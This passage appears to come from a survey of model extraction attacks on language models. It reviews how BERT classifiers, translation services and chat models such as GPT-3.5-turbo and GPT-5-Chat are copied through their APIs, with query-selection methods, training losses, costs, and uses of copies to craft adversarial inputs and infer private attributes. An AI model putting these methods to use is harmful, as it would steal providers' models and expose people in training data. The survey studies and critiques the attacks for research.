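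The copy agrees closely with its target on real questions but much less on other inputs. On new WIKI queries, made exactly like the ones it had trained on, the SQuAD copy agreed with its target at only 59.2 F1, and the RANDOM copy reached 50.5 on new RANDOM queries. Krishna and colleagues rightly conclude that the copy and its target are far from functionally equivalent. Still, in the experiment with five seeds, independently trained targets agreed with each other at only 53.0 on WIKI queries and 41.2 on RANDOM queries, so the copies followed their target more closely than another model trained on the owner's data would have. But on real questions, the independently trained targets agreed more closely (90.4) than the WIKI copy did with its target (86.6).

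### The attacker's choice of base model

An attacker may not know which pretrained model the target came from. Krishna and colleagues first tested this situation with the two sizes of BERT, BERT-base (12 layers) and BERT-large (24 layers), using WIKI queries.

| Target | Copy | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | large | 77.8 | 86.1 |
| base | large | 76.3 | 84.2 |
| base | base | 75.7 | 83.0 |
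| large | base | 72.5 | 81.2 |

The larger copy always performed better, even when the target was base-size. For a copy of a given size, a target of the same size worked better. This was true even for BERT-base copies, which performed better with a BERT-base target than with the more accurate BERT-large.

They then tried XLNet-large, a different pretrained model that did better than BERT on many tasks. It scored 89.2 on SQuAD when trained on a BERT-large target's answers to WIKI queries, three points more than a BERT-large copy. So an attacker did best to start from the strongest model available, and matching the target's model mattered less. This suggests that the attack needs good pretraining but doesn't depend on sharing the target's pretrained weights.

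Krishna and colleagues also tested two defences, discussed in the section on defences: detecting nonsense queries and returning a few deliberately wrong answers.

### Real text from the wrong source

Most attackers can find text that is at least roughly relevant. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021), He, Lyu and colleagues attacked four BERT classifiers, using Amazon reviews and articles from CNN and the Daily Mail as queries. Two of the targets classified the sentiment of Trustpilot and Yelp reviews. The other two sorted AG News items into four topics and blog posts into ten. The table gives accuracy with the query source that better suited each target, which was news for AG News and reviews for the rest. The query budgets are multiples of the target's training set size.

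| Target | Training examples | Target's accuracy | Copy, 0.1× queries | Copy, 1× | Copy, 5× | Google's price for 1× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | 22,142 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 85.3 | 85.8 | $22 |
| Yelp | 520,000 | 95.6 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 95.0 | $520 |
| AG News | 112,000 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 90.5 | 92.3 | $112 |
| Blog | 7,098 | 97.1 | 36.8 | 88.2 | 92.8 | $7 |

A tenth of the usual budget was enough for three of the four classifiers. The exception was the blog classifier, since a tenth of its budget is only about 710 queries for ten topics. With news articles as queries the result was even worse, 18.0%, and half the budget raised it only to 32.9%. He and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples, but their training schedule probably contributed. They trained every model for four passes through its data in batches of 64, which gives fewer than fifty weight updates for 710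 examples. Later work got usable copies from fewer queries by training for longer.

### Using the copy to fool the target

He and colleagues then used their copies to find inputs that the target would get wrong. An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a model fail. The best way to choose the change is to compute the gradient, which shows how strongly each word affects the model's error. An API doesn't return gradients, but an attacker with a copy can compute the copy's. *Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks* had already done this a year earlier, in 2020. It used Krishna and colleagues' query generators to copy a question-answering model, then tried the copy's adversarial examples on the target.

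For each text, He and colleagues found the words with the largest gradients in the copy, put plausible typing errors in them, such as a swapped letter or a neighbouring key, and sent the altered text to the target. With copies made at the 1× budget, the target misclassified 48.6% of the altered Trustpilot reviews, 35.5% of the Yelp reviews, 47.5% of the news items and 64.9% of the blog posts. For the best of three existing methods that don't use gradients, the rates were 27.5%, 18.5%, 25.6% and 52.9%.

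The comparison by He and colleagues gave no figure for typing errors in randomly chosen words. BERT generally handles misspellings poorly, so some of these failures might have happened without the copy. The effect of the query budget is better evidence that the copy helped. With five times as many queries, the rates rose by 6 to 12 points for Yelp, news and blogs, though they fell slightly for Trustpilot, where the copy had hardly improved.

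The choice of base model mattered more for the attack than it had for accuracy, so copies that are about equally accurate can differ widely in how useful they are for planning one. He and colleagues made BERT-base copies of six news classifiers, each classifier built on a different pretrained model. The copies' accuracy stayed between 89.3% and 90.5%, but the typing errors fooled a BERT-base target 47.5% of the time and a target built on RoBERTa-large, a retrained and improved BERT, only 27.7% of the time.

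### Inferring private attributes through the copy

A copy also gives the attacker access to internal vectors that the API hides. In *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021), Chen, He and colleagues asked whether these vectors reveal personal information about the people whose texts trained the target. They tried to infer the age group and gender of people who wrote Trustpilot reviews and blog posts, and to detect mentions of five frequently named people in news items.

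The attacker first copies the model in the usual way. The attacker also needs a small set of texts whose attribute they already know, in this case a tenth of the data. They run these texts through the copy and train a small network to predict the attribute from the resulting vectors. Finally, they apply the network to texts from the target's training set.

Chen and colleagues reported "empirical privacy", which is 100 minus the attacker's score. The table below shows the attacker's score instead, as accuracy in the first two rows and F1 in the third. Each copy was made with a 1× budget, using reviews for Trustpilot and Blog and news for AG News.

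| Attribute | Guessing the most common value | Vectors from BERT before fine-tuning | Vectors from the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot, age and gender | 61.9 | 50.6 | 64.0 |
| Blog, age and gender | 50.4 | 56.0 | 65.7 |
| AG News, people named | 50.1 | 30.6 | 84.2 |

The copy barely beats guessing on Trustpilot, by two points, but the gain is moderate on blogs and very large on news. BERT without fine-tuning is a poor baseline because it did worse than guessing on two of the three datasets, which shouldn't happen with a network that can always predict the most common value.

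It is also unclear whether the information came from the target. The attacker must already hold the text whose author is in question, and the copy may simply be better than plain BERT at representing news or blogs. On AG News, copies made with CNN and Daily Mail articles gave the attacker a higher score (84.2) than copies made with AG News text (79.0). Chen and colleagues think this is because the target gives less confident answers on unfamiliar text, and such answers carry more information. A further control would be a BERT model fine-tuned to classify news without the target's help. If its vectors worked equally well, the attack's success would reflect what fine-tuned models represent in general and would not be evidence of a leak from this target's training data.

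### Copies that beat their targets

Every copy described so far has at best roughly matched its target on the target's own task. *Student Surpasses Teacher* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker with a different aim, a business that wants a good model for its own kind of text. The business has plenty of that text but no labels, so it gets labels from one or more commercial APIs and trains a model on them.

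The tests on live services covered sentiment in short film reviews and in financial text, and German-to-English translation of legal documents and the Koran. BLEU measures how much of a translation's wording matches a human translation, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Queries | Service | Service's score | Copy's score | Query cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (accuracy) | 9,613 | Google | 84.6 | 88.3 | $5 |
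| | | IBM | 87.3 | 89.2 | free |
| Financial text (accuracy) | 1,968 | Google | 68.4 | 83.9 | free |
| | | IBM | 58.7 | 85.0 | free |
| Legal translation (BLEU) | 2 million | Google | 30.4 | 32.0 | $6,822 |
| | | Bing | 34.2 | 35.5 | $3,396 |
| Koran translation (BLEU) | 579,000 | Google | 14.3 | 14.6 | $1,211 |
| | | Bing | 13.2 | 13.7 | $590 |

Each of the eight copies did better than the service it was trained to copy. Training a copy on the answers of two services usually improved it further. A copy trained on both Google's and IBM's answers reached 89.8% on financial text, but for legal translation, training on Bing's answers alone worked better than training on Bing's and Google's together. In a simulation on film reviews, Xu and colleagues split one training set among four target models. A copy trained on the answers of all four scored 89.2%, slightly more than the 88.6% scored by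 a copy of one target that had been trained on the whole set.

To explain these results they turn to the theory of domain adaptation, which deals with models that train on one kind of data and work on another. In outline, their formula is:

```
copy's error on the new text  ≤  target's error on its own kind of text
                                 + 2 × (distance between the two kinds of text)
                                 + disagreement between copy and target
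```

This limits how bad the copy can be, but it doesn't explain why the copy should be better. The target counts as a "copy" with zero disagreement, so the formula gives an even tighter limit on how bad it can be. A simpler explanation is that a service makes many unsystematic mistakes on unfamiliar text. A copy trained on thousands of its answers can learn the general pattern without learning each mistake, and it sees far more text of the relevant kind than the service did. Xu and colleagues suggest something similar when they discuss adding noise to answers, which hurt their simulated targets more than the copies.

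The jump from 58.7% to 85.0% on financial text still seems too large for random errors alone to explain. Part of it might come from where IBM's service set the threshold between positive and negative, because the copies trained on its scores as well as its labels. The paper doesn't isolate the cause.

These copies do well on accuracy but poorly on fidelity. If a copy is right 85% of the time and the service is right 58.7% of the time, they must disagree on at least 26% of inputs. The savings also vary widely. Xu and colleagues estimate that human labels for the financial text would have cost $98. Human translations of the legal documents would have cost about $1.6 million, but there the improvement over the service was less than two BLEU points.

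### Getting by with a few hundred queries

Two papers from 2023 again studied how to choose queries, this time for BERT targets that gave only hard labels. In *MeaeQ*, Dai, Lv and colleagues noticed that random Wikipedia sentences are a bad match for some tasks. When they sent such sentences to a hate-speech detector, it returned one label up to thirty times as often as the other, and a copy trained on a few hundred of these answers learned to give every text the same label.

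MeaeQ selects its queries in two steps before sending any. It first filters sentences from Wikipedia with a public language-inference model of the kind trained on MNLI. Each sentence is a premise, and the hypothesis is a short description of the task, such as "This is a movie review." MeaeQ keeps the sentence if the model gives at least a 95% chance that the premise implies the hypothesis. It then removes repetition by grouping the remaining sentences into clusters by meaning and choosing the one nearest the centre of each. With a budget of 300 queries, it makes 300 clusters.

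The table gives average agreement with the target over ten runs. Uncertainty selection is Pal and colleagues' method of picking the texts on which the copy's predictions are least certain.

| Target | Queries | Random sentences | Uncertainty selection | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2 | 53.2 | 75.8 |
| Hate speech | 574 | 47.7 | 78.7 | 81.0 |
| IMDB | 120 | 53.4 | 56.3 | 65.3 |
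| IMDB | 320 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 79.9 |
| SST-2 | 201 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| SST-2 | 536 | 78.6 | 82.8 | 86.5 |
| AG News | 360 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 81.9 |
| AG News | 960 | 82.3 | 84.0 | 85.3 |

Selection matters much more here than it did for Pal and colleagues, whose best method usually gained only a few points at 30,000 queries. The gains are largest for hate speech, which is rare in Wikipedia, and smallest for news, which Wikipedia resembles. They also shrink as the query budget grows. An attacker who has relevant text can do better still. With 320 random reviews from IMDB's training set as queries, the copy agreed with the IMDB target 84.7% of the time, nearly five points more than with MeaeQ.

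In *Marich* (2023), Karmakar and Basu chose queries in rounds, like Pal and colleagues, but derived their method from a single objective. With T for the target, C for the copy, L for the loss and H for entropy, they try to maximise

```
− L( T(x), C(x) ) + H( C(x) ),   averaged over the queries x
```

The first term rewards a copy that matches the target, and the second favours queries on which the copy is unsure. Karmakar and Basu prove that a high value of this objective means the two models' distributions of answers are close and the copy shares a lot of information with the target. The proof about distributions assumes that the copy's answers are never more uncertain than the target's. That is doubtful for a half-trained copy of a confident classifier, so the objective is a sensible guide but does not guarantee a close match.

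Each round applies three filters. The first keeps the texts with the highest entropy. The second groups these by how their entropy would change if the input changed slightly, then picks from different groups for variety. The third keeps the texts most similar to earlier queries that the copy still gets wrong.

Their text experiment copied a BERT model that sorted BBC News articles with 98.65% accuracy, using queries from AG News. With 1,070 queries, the copy reached 87.0%, against 76.4% for the best competing method. Elsewhere the same paper reports 85.5% with 474 queries, against 79.3% for the best competitor. If both results are right, the best competing accuracy fell when the number of queries more than doubled, so random variation between runs must be large. Dai and colleagues also object to this kind of set-up, because an attacker who has a ready-made news data set already knows a good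 deal about the target's training data.

Karmakar and Basu then used the copy for membership inference, working out whether a given text was in the target's training data. They succeeded 94.4% of the time, compared with 98.6% when they attacked the target directly. However, the training texts all came from BBC News and the other texts all came from AG News, so an attack could score well by recognising the source. These figures are therefore weak evidence that the copy exposes individual training articles.

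### How the services have changed

Except for the translation services, the targets in all these experiments were classifiers for one task, and most were built on a base model that anyone could download. That was already changing in 2023, when Dai and colleagues' final experiment targeted gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT. Instead of fine-tuning a hate-speech detector, they prompted the model to label numbered sentences "Hate" or "Nohate". It was right 83.3% of the time with no training examples. About 1,531 MeaeQ queries produced a RoBERTa-large copy with 79.5% accuracy and 85.4% agreement with the target, the best of ten runs. Random sentences gave 64.4% accuracy and 59.8% agreement.

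So the old attack still worked when a general language model did the classifying, but the copy reproduced only one narrow use of gpt-3.5-turbo. An attacker who wants to copy more of the model can't download its starting weights, as an attacker on a BERT service could. The result with XLNet suggests that starting from another strong pretrained model might also work, though Krishna and colleagues tested this only on picking answers out of a paragraph.

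*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) counts the BERT attacks among the technical foundations of a newer threat, in which attackers collect a large language model's answers through many accounts. The lessons about query budgets carry over only partly. For BERT copies, extra queries brought smaller and smaller gains and at worst lowered accuracy by about a point. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) varied the budget of four attacks on large language models from 100 queries upwards. Only one attack produced slightly more capable copies as the budget grew. Another produced markedly worse copies at 10,000 queries than at 1,000. Copies from the other two stayed capable but lost much of their resemblance to the target at 10,000.

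## Training a copy on generated text

In the experiment with gpt-3.5-turbo, each query returned only one label, although the model can generate long text. An attacker who asks for a passage gets much more training data per query, because every token of the answer is a hard label that the copy can train on.

*DistillGuard* tested how much a copy gains from the working and explanations in a model's answers. A copy trained on 10,000 full answers from an open model, Qwen3-14B, solved 67.8% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while a copy trained on the same answers without the working solved 31.4%. Some of that drop may be due to habit rather than missing knowledge, because a copy trained only on results learns to state a result at once, and language models do worse at mathematics when they skip the working. Removing the explanations did no harm on programming tasks, where the code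 is most of the answer.

Passages are harder to score than labels. A review is either positive or negative, but "Thank you." and "Many thanks." are both good translations of "Danke schön." A model can also always pick the most probable next token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Chat services usually draw at random, so the same question can get different answers, and an attacker who asks once sees only one of them.

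### The loss on a three-token answer

The standard way to train on passages is sequence-level distillation, which Kim and Rush introduced in 2016 to shrink translation models. It is plain imitation: the copy learns to give a high probability to whatever the target wrote. For a prompt x and a target's answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the answer:

```
L = − Σ ln C( yⱼ | x, y₁ ... yⱼ₋₁ ),   summed over the tokens j = 1 ... n
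```

C(yⱼ | ...) is the probability the copy gives to the target's next token after reading the prompt and the target's earlier tokens. Suppose the prompt asks for a translation of "Danke schön." and the target answers "Thank you." in three tokens. (The probabilities are invented.)

| Target's token | Copy's probability for it | Loss, −ln |
|---|---|---|
| Thank | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| you | 0.9 | 0.11 |
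| . | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Whole answer | 0.36 | 1.02 |

The three probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole answer, and their losses add up to its total loss. Training pushes all three probabilities towards 1, and it pushes hardest on "Thank", which the copy gave the lowest probability. Suppose the copy had also given "Many" a probability of 0.4 as the first word. The probabilities of all possible first words must sum to 1, so raising the probability of "Thank" lowers that of "Many", even though "Many thanks." is also a good answer.

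With the target's full probabilities this would not happen. Say the target gives "Thank" 0.55, "Many" 0.40 and everything else 0.05, while the copy gives 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

```
KL(T‖C) = Σ T(v) ln( T(v) / C(v) ),   summed over the possible next tokens v
        = 0.55 ln(0.55/0.50) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.40) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10)  ≈  0.02
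```

The copy is already nearly right and should hardly change, but the attacker, seeing only the token "Thank", would conclude that the copy should be much more confident.

Plain imitation, like training on the target's probabilities, moves the copy toward the target's full distribution if there are enough random draws. If the attacker asked 100 times, about 55 answers would start with "Thank" and 40 with "Many", and training would push the copy toward those proportions. Averaged over answers drawn from the target's own probabilities, the loss L equals the KL divergence plus a constant that doesn't depend on the copy. With greedy decoding, the target would start every answer with "Thank", and the copy would learn to give that word all the probability. With few queries, the copy has to infer the target's other likely answers from scattered single draws.

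### From labels to translations

Translation was a natural first step beyond classifiers because the source sentence limits how much good answers can differ. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) first copied their own target models, which they had trained to translate German TED talks into English. They scored each copy by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. They also computed BLEU between the copy's output and the target's to measure fidelity.

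The target translation model scored 34.6 BLEU. A copy with the same architecture, trained on the target's translations of the same talks, scored 34.4. A copy with a different architecture, trained on the target's translations of European Parliament proceedings, scored 33.8 but needed three times as much data. When the copies' outputs were compared with the target's, the first copy scored 69.7 BLEU and the second 63.2. Two models trained on identical human translations with different random seeds scored 62.1 against each other, so only the copies made under favourable conditions were clearly closer to the target than an independently trained model would be.

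One copy also learned faster than its target had. Wallace and colleagues think this is because machine translations are simpler and more regular than human ones, so there is less to learn.

They then copied the live English-to-German services of Google, Bing and Systran. They sent each service about 4.5 million English sentences from WMT14, a standard translation data set, and got back only the translated text. They then trained a standard translation network on the pairs of English sentences and German translations.

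| Test text | | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | service | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | copy | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| TED talks | service | 32.0 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| | copy | 31.1 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

The result for Nepali to English is more impressive because so little human-translated text exists to learn from. Google scored 22.1, the copy 22.0 and the best public system 15.1. The copy needed about 2.1 million Nepali sentences from Wikipedia and the web, none with a human translation.

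Wallace and colleagues put the cost of the German data at as little as $10, assuming automated use of a free public demo. At list prices, the same translations would have cost $12,803 from Google or $6,000 from Bing, which is still cheap compared with commissioning 4.5 million human translations.

The copies were also useful for planning attacks. Changing the temperature in a cry for help from 100°F to 102°F made Google's German translation give it as 22°C. As a control, which He and colleagues' BERT experiment lacked, Wallace and colleagues built attacks using a similar network trained on ordinary human translations. Those attacks worked on Google's system 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks built using the copy.

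### One skill from a chat model

The copies needed millions of queries partly because they had to learn to translate from the target's answers. Attackers who copy large language models start from pretrained models and need far fewer queries. In *Model Leeching*, Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023) copied only ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's ability to answer SQuAD's reading questions. They put each passage and question into a template that instructed the model to return only the exact answer and the sentence containing it, in a fixed format, or "UNSURE" if it could not tell.

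The researchers sent ChatGPT about 100,000 questions and got 83,335 usable answers. The other requests failed or returned malformed answers. Collecting the answers took 48 hours and cost $50. The researchers fine-tuned six small pretrained models on most of the usable answers. The best copy, built on RoBERTa-large, gave an answer identical to ChatGPT's 73% of the time. Compared with the human answers, the copy scored 75% for exact matches and 87 for F1, while ChatGPT scored 74% and 87.

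The questions came from a data set that already includes human answers, so matching ChatGPT here does little to show that the attack is useful. Birch and colleagues trained the same small models on the human answers, and these did about as well on SQuAD as the models trained on ChatGPT's answers. They agreed less with ChatGPT, by up to 10 points on exact matches and 5 on F1. F1 gives credit for partial overlap, so the difference is probably largely in where ChatGPT's answers begin and end. The attack makes more sense for someone who has questions but no answers. Birch and colleagues estimate that a commercial labelling service would have charged $3,600 for the answers.

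The training signal in Model Leeching is still close to a label, since the attacker keeps only a short answer from each reply. Krishna and colleagues' copy of a BERT model, trained on nonsense questions, reached nearly the same F1 as Model Leeching's copy, at 86.1. Model Leeching added a way to get uniform training data from a model that tends to reply conversationally.

### Growing the questions from the answers

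QEDKS (2026), Li and colleagues' method for "query-efficient domain knowledge stealing", needs only a few questions to start, whereas Model Leeching needs a ready-made list. It begins with seed questions about a field such as medicine, fills in templates to make more, and then asks follow-up questions about things the target mentioned. For example, if an answer about high blood pressure mentioned ACE inhibitors, the attacker would then ask what those are. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* describes a run in which three seeds grew into 1,000 queries, with 498 from templates and 499 follow-ups. The attacker then trains the copy simply to imitate the target's complete answers.

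An attacker always has more possible follow-up questions than its budget allows, so it has to choose among them. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) ran an attacker modelled on Li and colleagues' work. It chooses by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. For the three-token answer above, that is e^(1.02/3), or about 1.4, so the copy was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 1.4 equally likely tokens each time. The attacker collects the names and terms in each answer, turns them into candidate questions and asks the ones on which the copy has the highest perplexity. Every ten steps it groups similar candidates together to avoid repeating questions. This is essentially Pal and colleagues' uncertainty selection, with a pool that grows with each answer from the target.

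A copy can be unsure about a topic because the topic matters and the copy hasn't learned it yet, or because the topic is obscure. Perplexity doesn't distinguish these cases, and Dai and Dong built a defence on this weakness (see the section on defences). There is also little evidence that the perplexity step helps. In the matched comparison covered later, QEDKS produced the copies that most resembled the target, but the perplexity step was switched off, so that result came from the templates and follow-ups, or from training on complete answers.

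### Learning from the copy's own attempts

In all the methods so far, the copy only ever sees the target's answers. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, My LoRD*, argue that this fits badly with how developers make chat models. After a model has learned from examples, its developer usually trains it further by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to earn a high reward without drifting far from where it started. In the ideal case, the result is

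```
T(y|x)  ∝  T₀(y|x) · e^( R(x,y) / β )
```

where T₀ is the model before this stage, R is the reward, and β sets how strongly the training resists change. If one answer earns a reward 1 higher than another and β is 0.5, RLHF multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e², about 7.4.

On this account, RLHF works by widening the gap between better and worse answers. Plain imitation raises the probability of one answer without directly constraining the others. Liang and colleagues expect a copy trained by imitation on few queries to memorise particular sentences, which they call "preference overfitting". They also say that imitation would ideally need to cover all V^N possible answers of length N from a vocabulary of V tokens, while a copy that explores on its own needs only a constant number of queries per prompt.

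Their method, LoRD (locality reinforced distillation), sends each prompt to the target once and then works in rounds on the attacker's machine:

1. The copy writes two answers of its own to the prompt, at random.
2. After the next round of training, the attacker checks how the copy's probability for each of the two has changed. The one that gained more becomes the positive example, y⁺, and the other the negative, y⁻.
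3. If the positive example passes neither of two thresholds, one for its gain and one for its probability, the target's answer y* takes its place.
4. The copy trains to widen the gap between good and bad, using this loss:

```
L = ln( C(y⁻|x) / C(y⁺|x) )  +  clip( ln( C(y⁻|x) / C(y*|x) ) )
```

Step 2 is based on the idea that training the copy towards the target's answer also makes similar answers more likely. Suppose the copy proposed "Many thanks." and "Thanks beautiful." for "Danke schön.", and the target answered "Thank you." After some training towards the target's answer, the probability of "Many thanks." has risen from 0.20 to 0.24, and that of "Thanks beautiful." has fallen from 0.05 to 0.03. "Many thanks." therefore becomes the positive example. The first term of the loss is then ln(0.03/0.24), or −2.08, and training lowers it further by making "Many thanks." more likely, whereas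 plain imitation would have made that answer less likely.

The second term ties the copy to the text the target generated, and clipping limits the term's size. Without this term, the copy would soon be learning only from its own preferences, and in Liang and colleagues' test, training did not converge. The full method also passes the loss through a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve from logistic regression, though they found the sigmoid wasn't essential.

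The theoretical argument is weaker than it looks. An attacker who samples answers from an aligned model already sees the effects of RLHF, and minimising the average loss of plain imitation leads to that model's distribution, as it would to any other's. Liang and colleagues accept that with enough samples every method reaches the same result. Their proof also assumes that the loss can fall to zero, which requires a target that always gives the same answer. The number of possible answers is irrelevant too, since neural networks generalise from a tiny fraction of them. Only experiments can settle the remaining claim, which is about efficiency with few queries.

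The main target was GPT-3.5-turbo, and the copy was Llama3-8B, an open model. The results are averages over five training runs. The first four rows of the table give BLEU scores, converted here to a 100-point scale, and the last row gives accuracy.

| Task | Queries | Target | Copy before training | Plain imitation | LoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 16 | 31.3 | 10.5 | 24.5 | 24.9 |
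| German to English | 16 | 37.7 | 13.0 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Finnish to English | 16 | 25.2 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 19.6 |
| Questions to database queries (WikiSQL) | 64 | 24.4 | 8.1 | 18.8 | 20.4 |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 64 | 82.8 | 62.2 | 76.0 | 78.5 |

LoRD scores higher than plain imitation in every row, but most of the leads are no larger than the spread between runs. The two methods are about equal on summarising. The PIQA result is the most convincing, and LoRD also reached its highest score there with about 87% fewer queries than plain imitation.

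Training on sixteen sentences more than doubled a translation score, though sixteen sentences are too few to teach a model Czech. The WikiSQL results suggest an explanation. By one measure of overlap, the untrained copy's output contained 66% of the correct query's wording, but only 23% of that output matched the query. After plain imitation, both figures were 56%. So the copy had been surrounding its queries with other text, and 64 examples taught it to stop. Much of the improvement in the table is probably of this kind, which bears on whether copies gain ability or only style.

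Liang and colleagues tested their account of memorising more directly by comparing how the models rank candidate tokens. On new text, the rank correlation with the target was 0.64 for LoRD's copy and 0.27 for the copy trained by plain imitation, but Llama3 scored 0.68 before any training. LoRD seems to have preserved a ranking that Llama3 already had, while plain imitation damaged it. The two trained copies were equally close to the target by KL divergence.

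They also tried to copy the target's safety training. On one set of risky conversations, an automatic toxicity score fell from 14.2 for the untrained copy to 8.3 with plain imitation and 6.5 with LoRD. On a second set, LoRD again had a lower toxicity score than plain imitation, but its profanity and severe toxicity scores were worse than those of plain imitation and slightly worse than those of the untrained copy.

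A simpler way to get preferences is to ask the target which of the copy's two answers is better, but this worked poorly. With 16 queries, the German copy scored at most 22.8 BLEU, against 27.1 for LoRD in the same comparison, and with 256 queries it scored 5 or below. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the first answer only a third of the time, although the order was random, so its choices depended partly on position. When both answers are poor, choosing the better one doesn't give the copy an example of a good answer.

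### A discriminator, or a fixed set of bad answers

Two further methods come from research on making small models cheaply, and they work just as well for an unauthorised copy. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with plain imitation. The copy never learns what to avoid, and it is trained only on the target's wording. If the target's answer begins with "Thank", the copy learns to predict the token after that, but in use it may begin with "Many" and have to continue from there. In a long answer, one early slip leads to text unlike anything in the copy's training data, and the errors build up.

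Generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2025, deals with both by training the copy on its own output. As in Shi and colleagues' attack on DatumBox, there are two networks in competition. The copy is the generator, and a discriminator D of similar size gives each answer a score. They pull in opposite directions on a single quantity:

```
V = − ln σ( D(y*) − D(y_C) ),   where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)
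```

Here y* is the target's answer and y_C is the copy's. The discriminator is trained to make V small by scoring the target's answers higher, and the copy is trained to make V large by writing answers that score higher. V is 0.13 when the target's answer scores 2 and the copy's scores 0, and it rises to 0.69 when the two scores are equal. The discriminator serves as the reward model that the attacker doesn't have.

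GAD takes a lot of compute because the copy has to write several new answers to every prompt at every step while a second large network, the discriminator, trains beside it. Training is also delicate, because the scores mean little if the discriminator is too weak, and if it gets too good, all the copy's answers score badly and the scores don't show how to improve.

SODA replaces the discriminator with a fixed set of bad examples. Before any training, the copy answers every prompt once. A short round of plain imitation follows, giving a starting model C_w. The copy then trains on pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that needs no reward model. The target's answer y* is the preferred one and the copy's original answer y₀ is the rejected one:

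```
L = − ln σ( β ln( C(y*|x) / C_w(y*|x) )  −  β ln( C(y₀|x) / C_w(y₀|x) ) )
```

At the start, C equals C_w, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the target's answer and halves the probability of the copy's old answer. The bracket becomes 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63.

Both methods have used GPT-5-Chat as the target, with prompts from real conversations between people and chatbots. GPT-4o graded the copy's answer and a reference answer of its own. A score of 50 means the two answers received equal grades.

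| Copy | Before training | Plain imitation | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

Over these and three other sets of prompts, SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average. Chen and colleagues took every figure except SODA's from the GAD paper, so small differences may come from the set-up. The difference in training time is much clearer, with Qwen2.5-7B taking about 40 hours to train with GAD and 4 with SODA on eight H100 processors.

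I would not read much into the scores themselves, were they mine to grade: GPT-5-Chat got only 51.7, just below the best copy.

An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be better than GPT-5-Chat in general, so the judge's scores probably reflect qualities that are easy to copy, such as tone and layout. Scores range by less than eight points from the weakest untrained copy to the target.

Chen and colleagues also varied the source of the rejected answers, which gives some evidence about whether a copy needs to keep learning from its latest attempts.

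| Rejected answers | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain imitation) | 47.5 | 47.6 |
| The copy's, from before training | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| The copy's, renewed at step 100 | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| The copy's, renewed at step 200 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| Another model family's | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Deliberately bad ones from GPT-4o-mini | 47.7 | 46.9 |

The copy's own mistakes made better negative examples than other models' mistakes, as Chen and colleagues had predicted. But mistakes the copy made during training worked less well than those it made before training, which casts some doubt on LoRD and GAD, since both rely on the copy's current output. Chen and colleagues think the later mistakes worked less well because a half-trained copy already writes decent answers, and rejecting those teaches it little. By the same reasoning, they expect SODA to work less well for copies with 72 billion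 parameters or more, whose untrained answers may rival the target's.

### What the service has to return

All these methods work with text alone. Only training on full distributions needs probabilities, and commercial services return few of them. GPT-3.5-turbo gave Liang and colleagues probabilities for at most five candidates per token. Copies they trained on these probabilities reached 75.9% accuracy on PIQA, against 76.0% for plain imitation on text. The test is weak because it used 64 queries on one task, but it gives no evidence that hiding probabilities would protect a language model much.

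| Method | Source of the questions | What the copy learns from | Commercial targets tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | public text | the target's translations | Google, Bing, Systran |
| Model Leeching | a data set and a template | short answers cut from the replies | ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo |
| QEDKS | seeds, templates, follow-ups | the target's full answers | GPT-4.1, in Dai and Dong's version |
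| LoRD | a data set | the target's answer and two of the copy's | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| GAD | a data set | a discriminator's scores | GPT-5-Chat |
| SODA | a data set | the target's answer paired with the copy's old one | GPT-5-Chat |

LoRD, GAD and SODA differ from plain imitation only in what happens on the attacker's own machines. The service receives the same prompts and returns the same answers in each case, so an attacker can pay for one set of answers and try every training method on it.

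## Whether a copy gains ability or only style

In the previous section, an automatic judge rated an 8-billion-parameter copy equal to GPT-5-Chat, though the copy had probably learned little more than tone and layout. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how much else a copy can learn from a large language model's answers.

### Copies that sounded like ChatGPT

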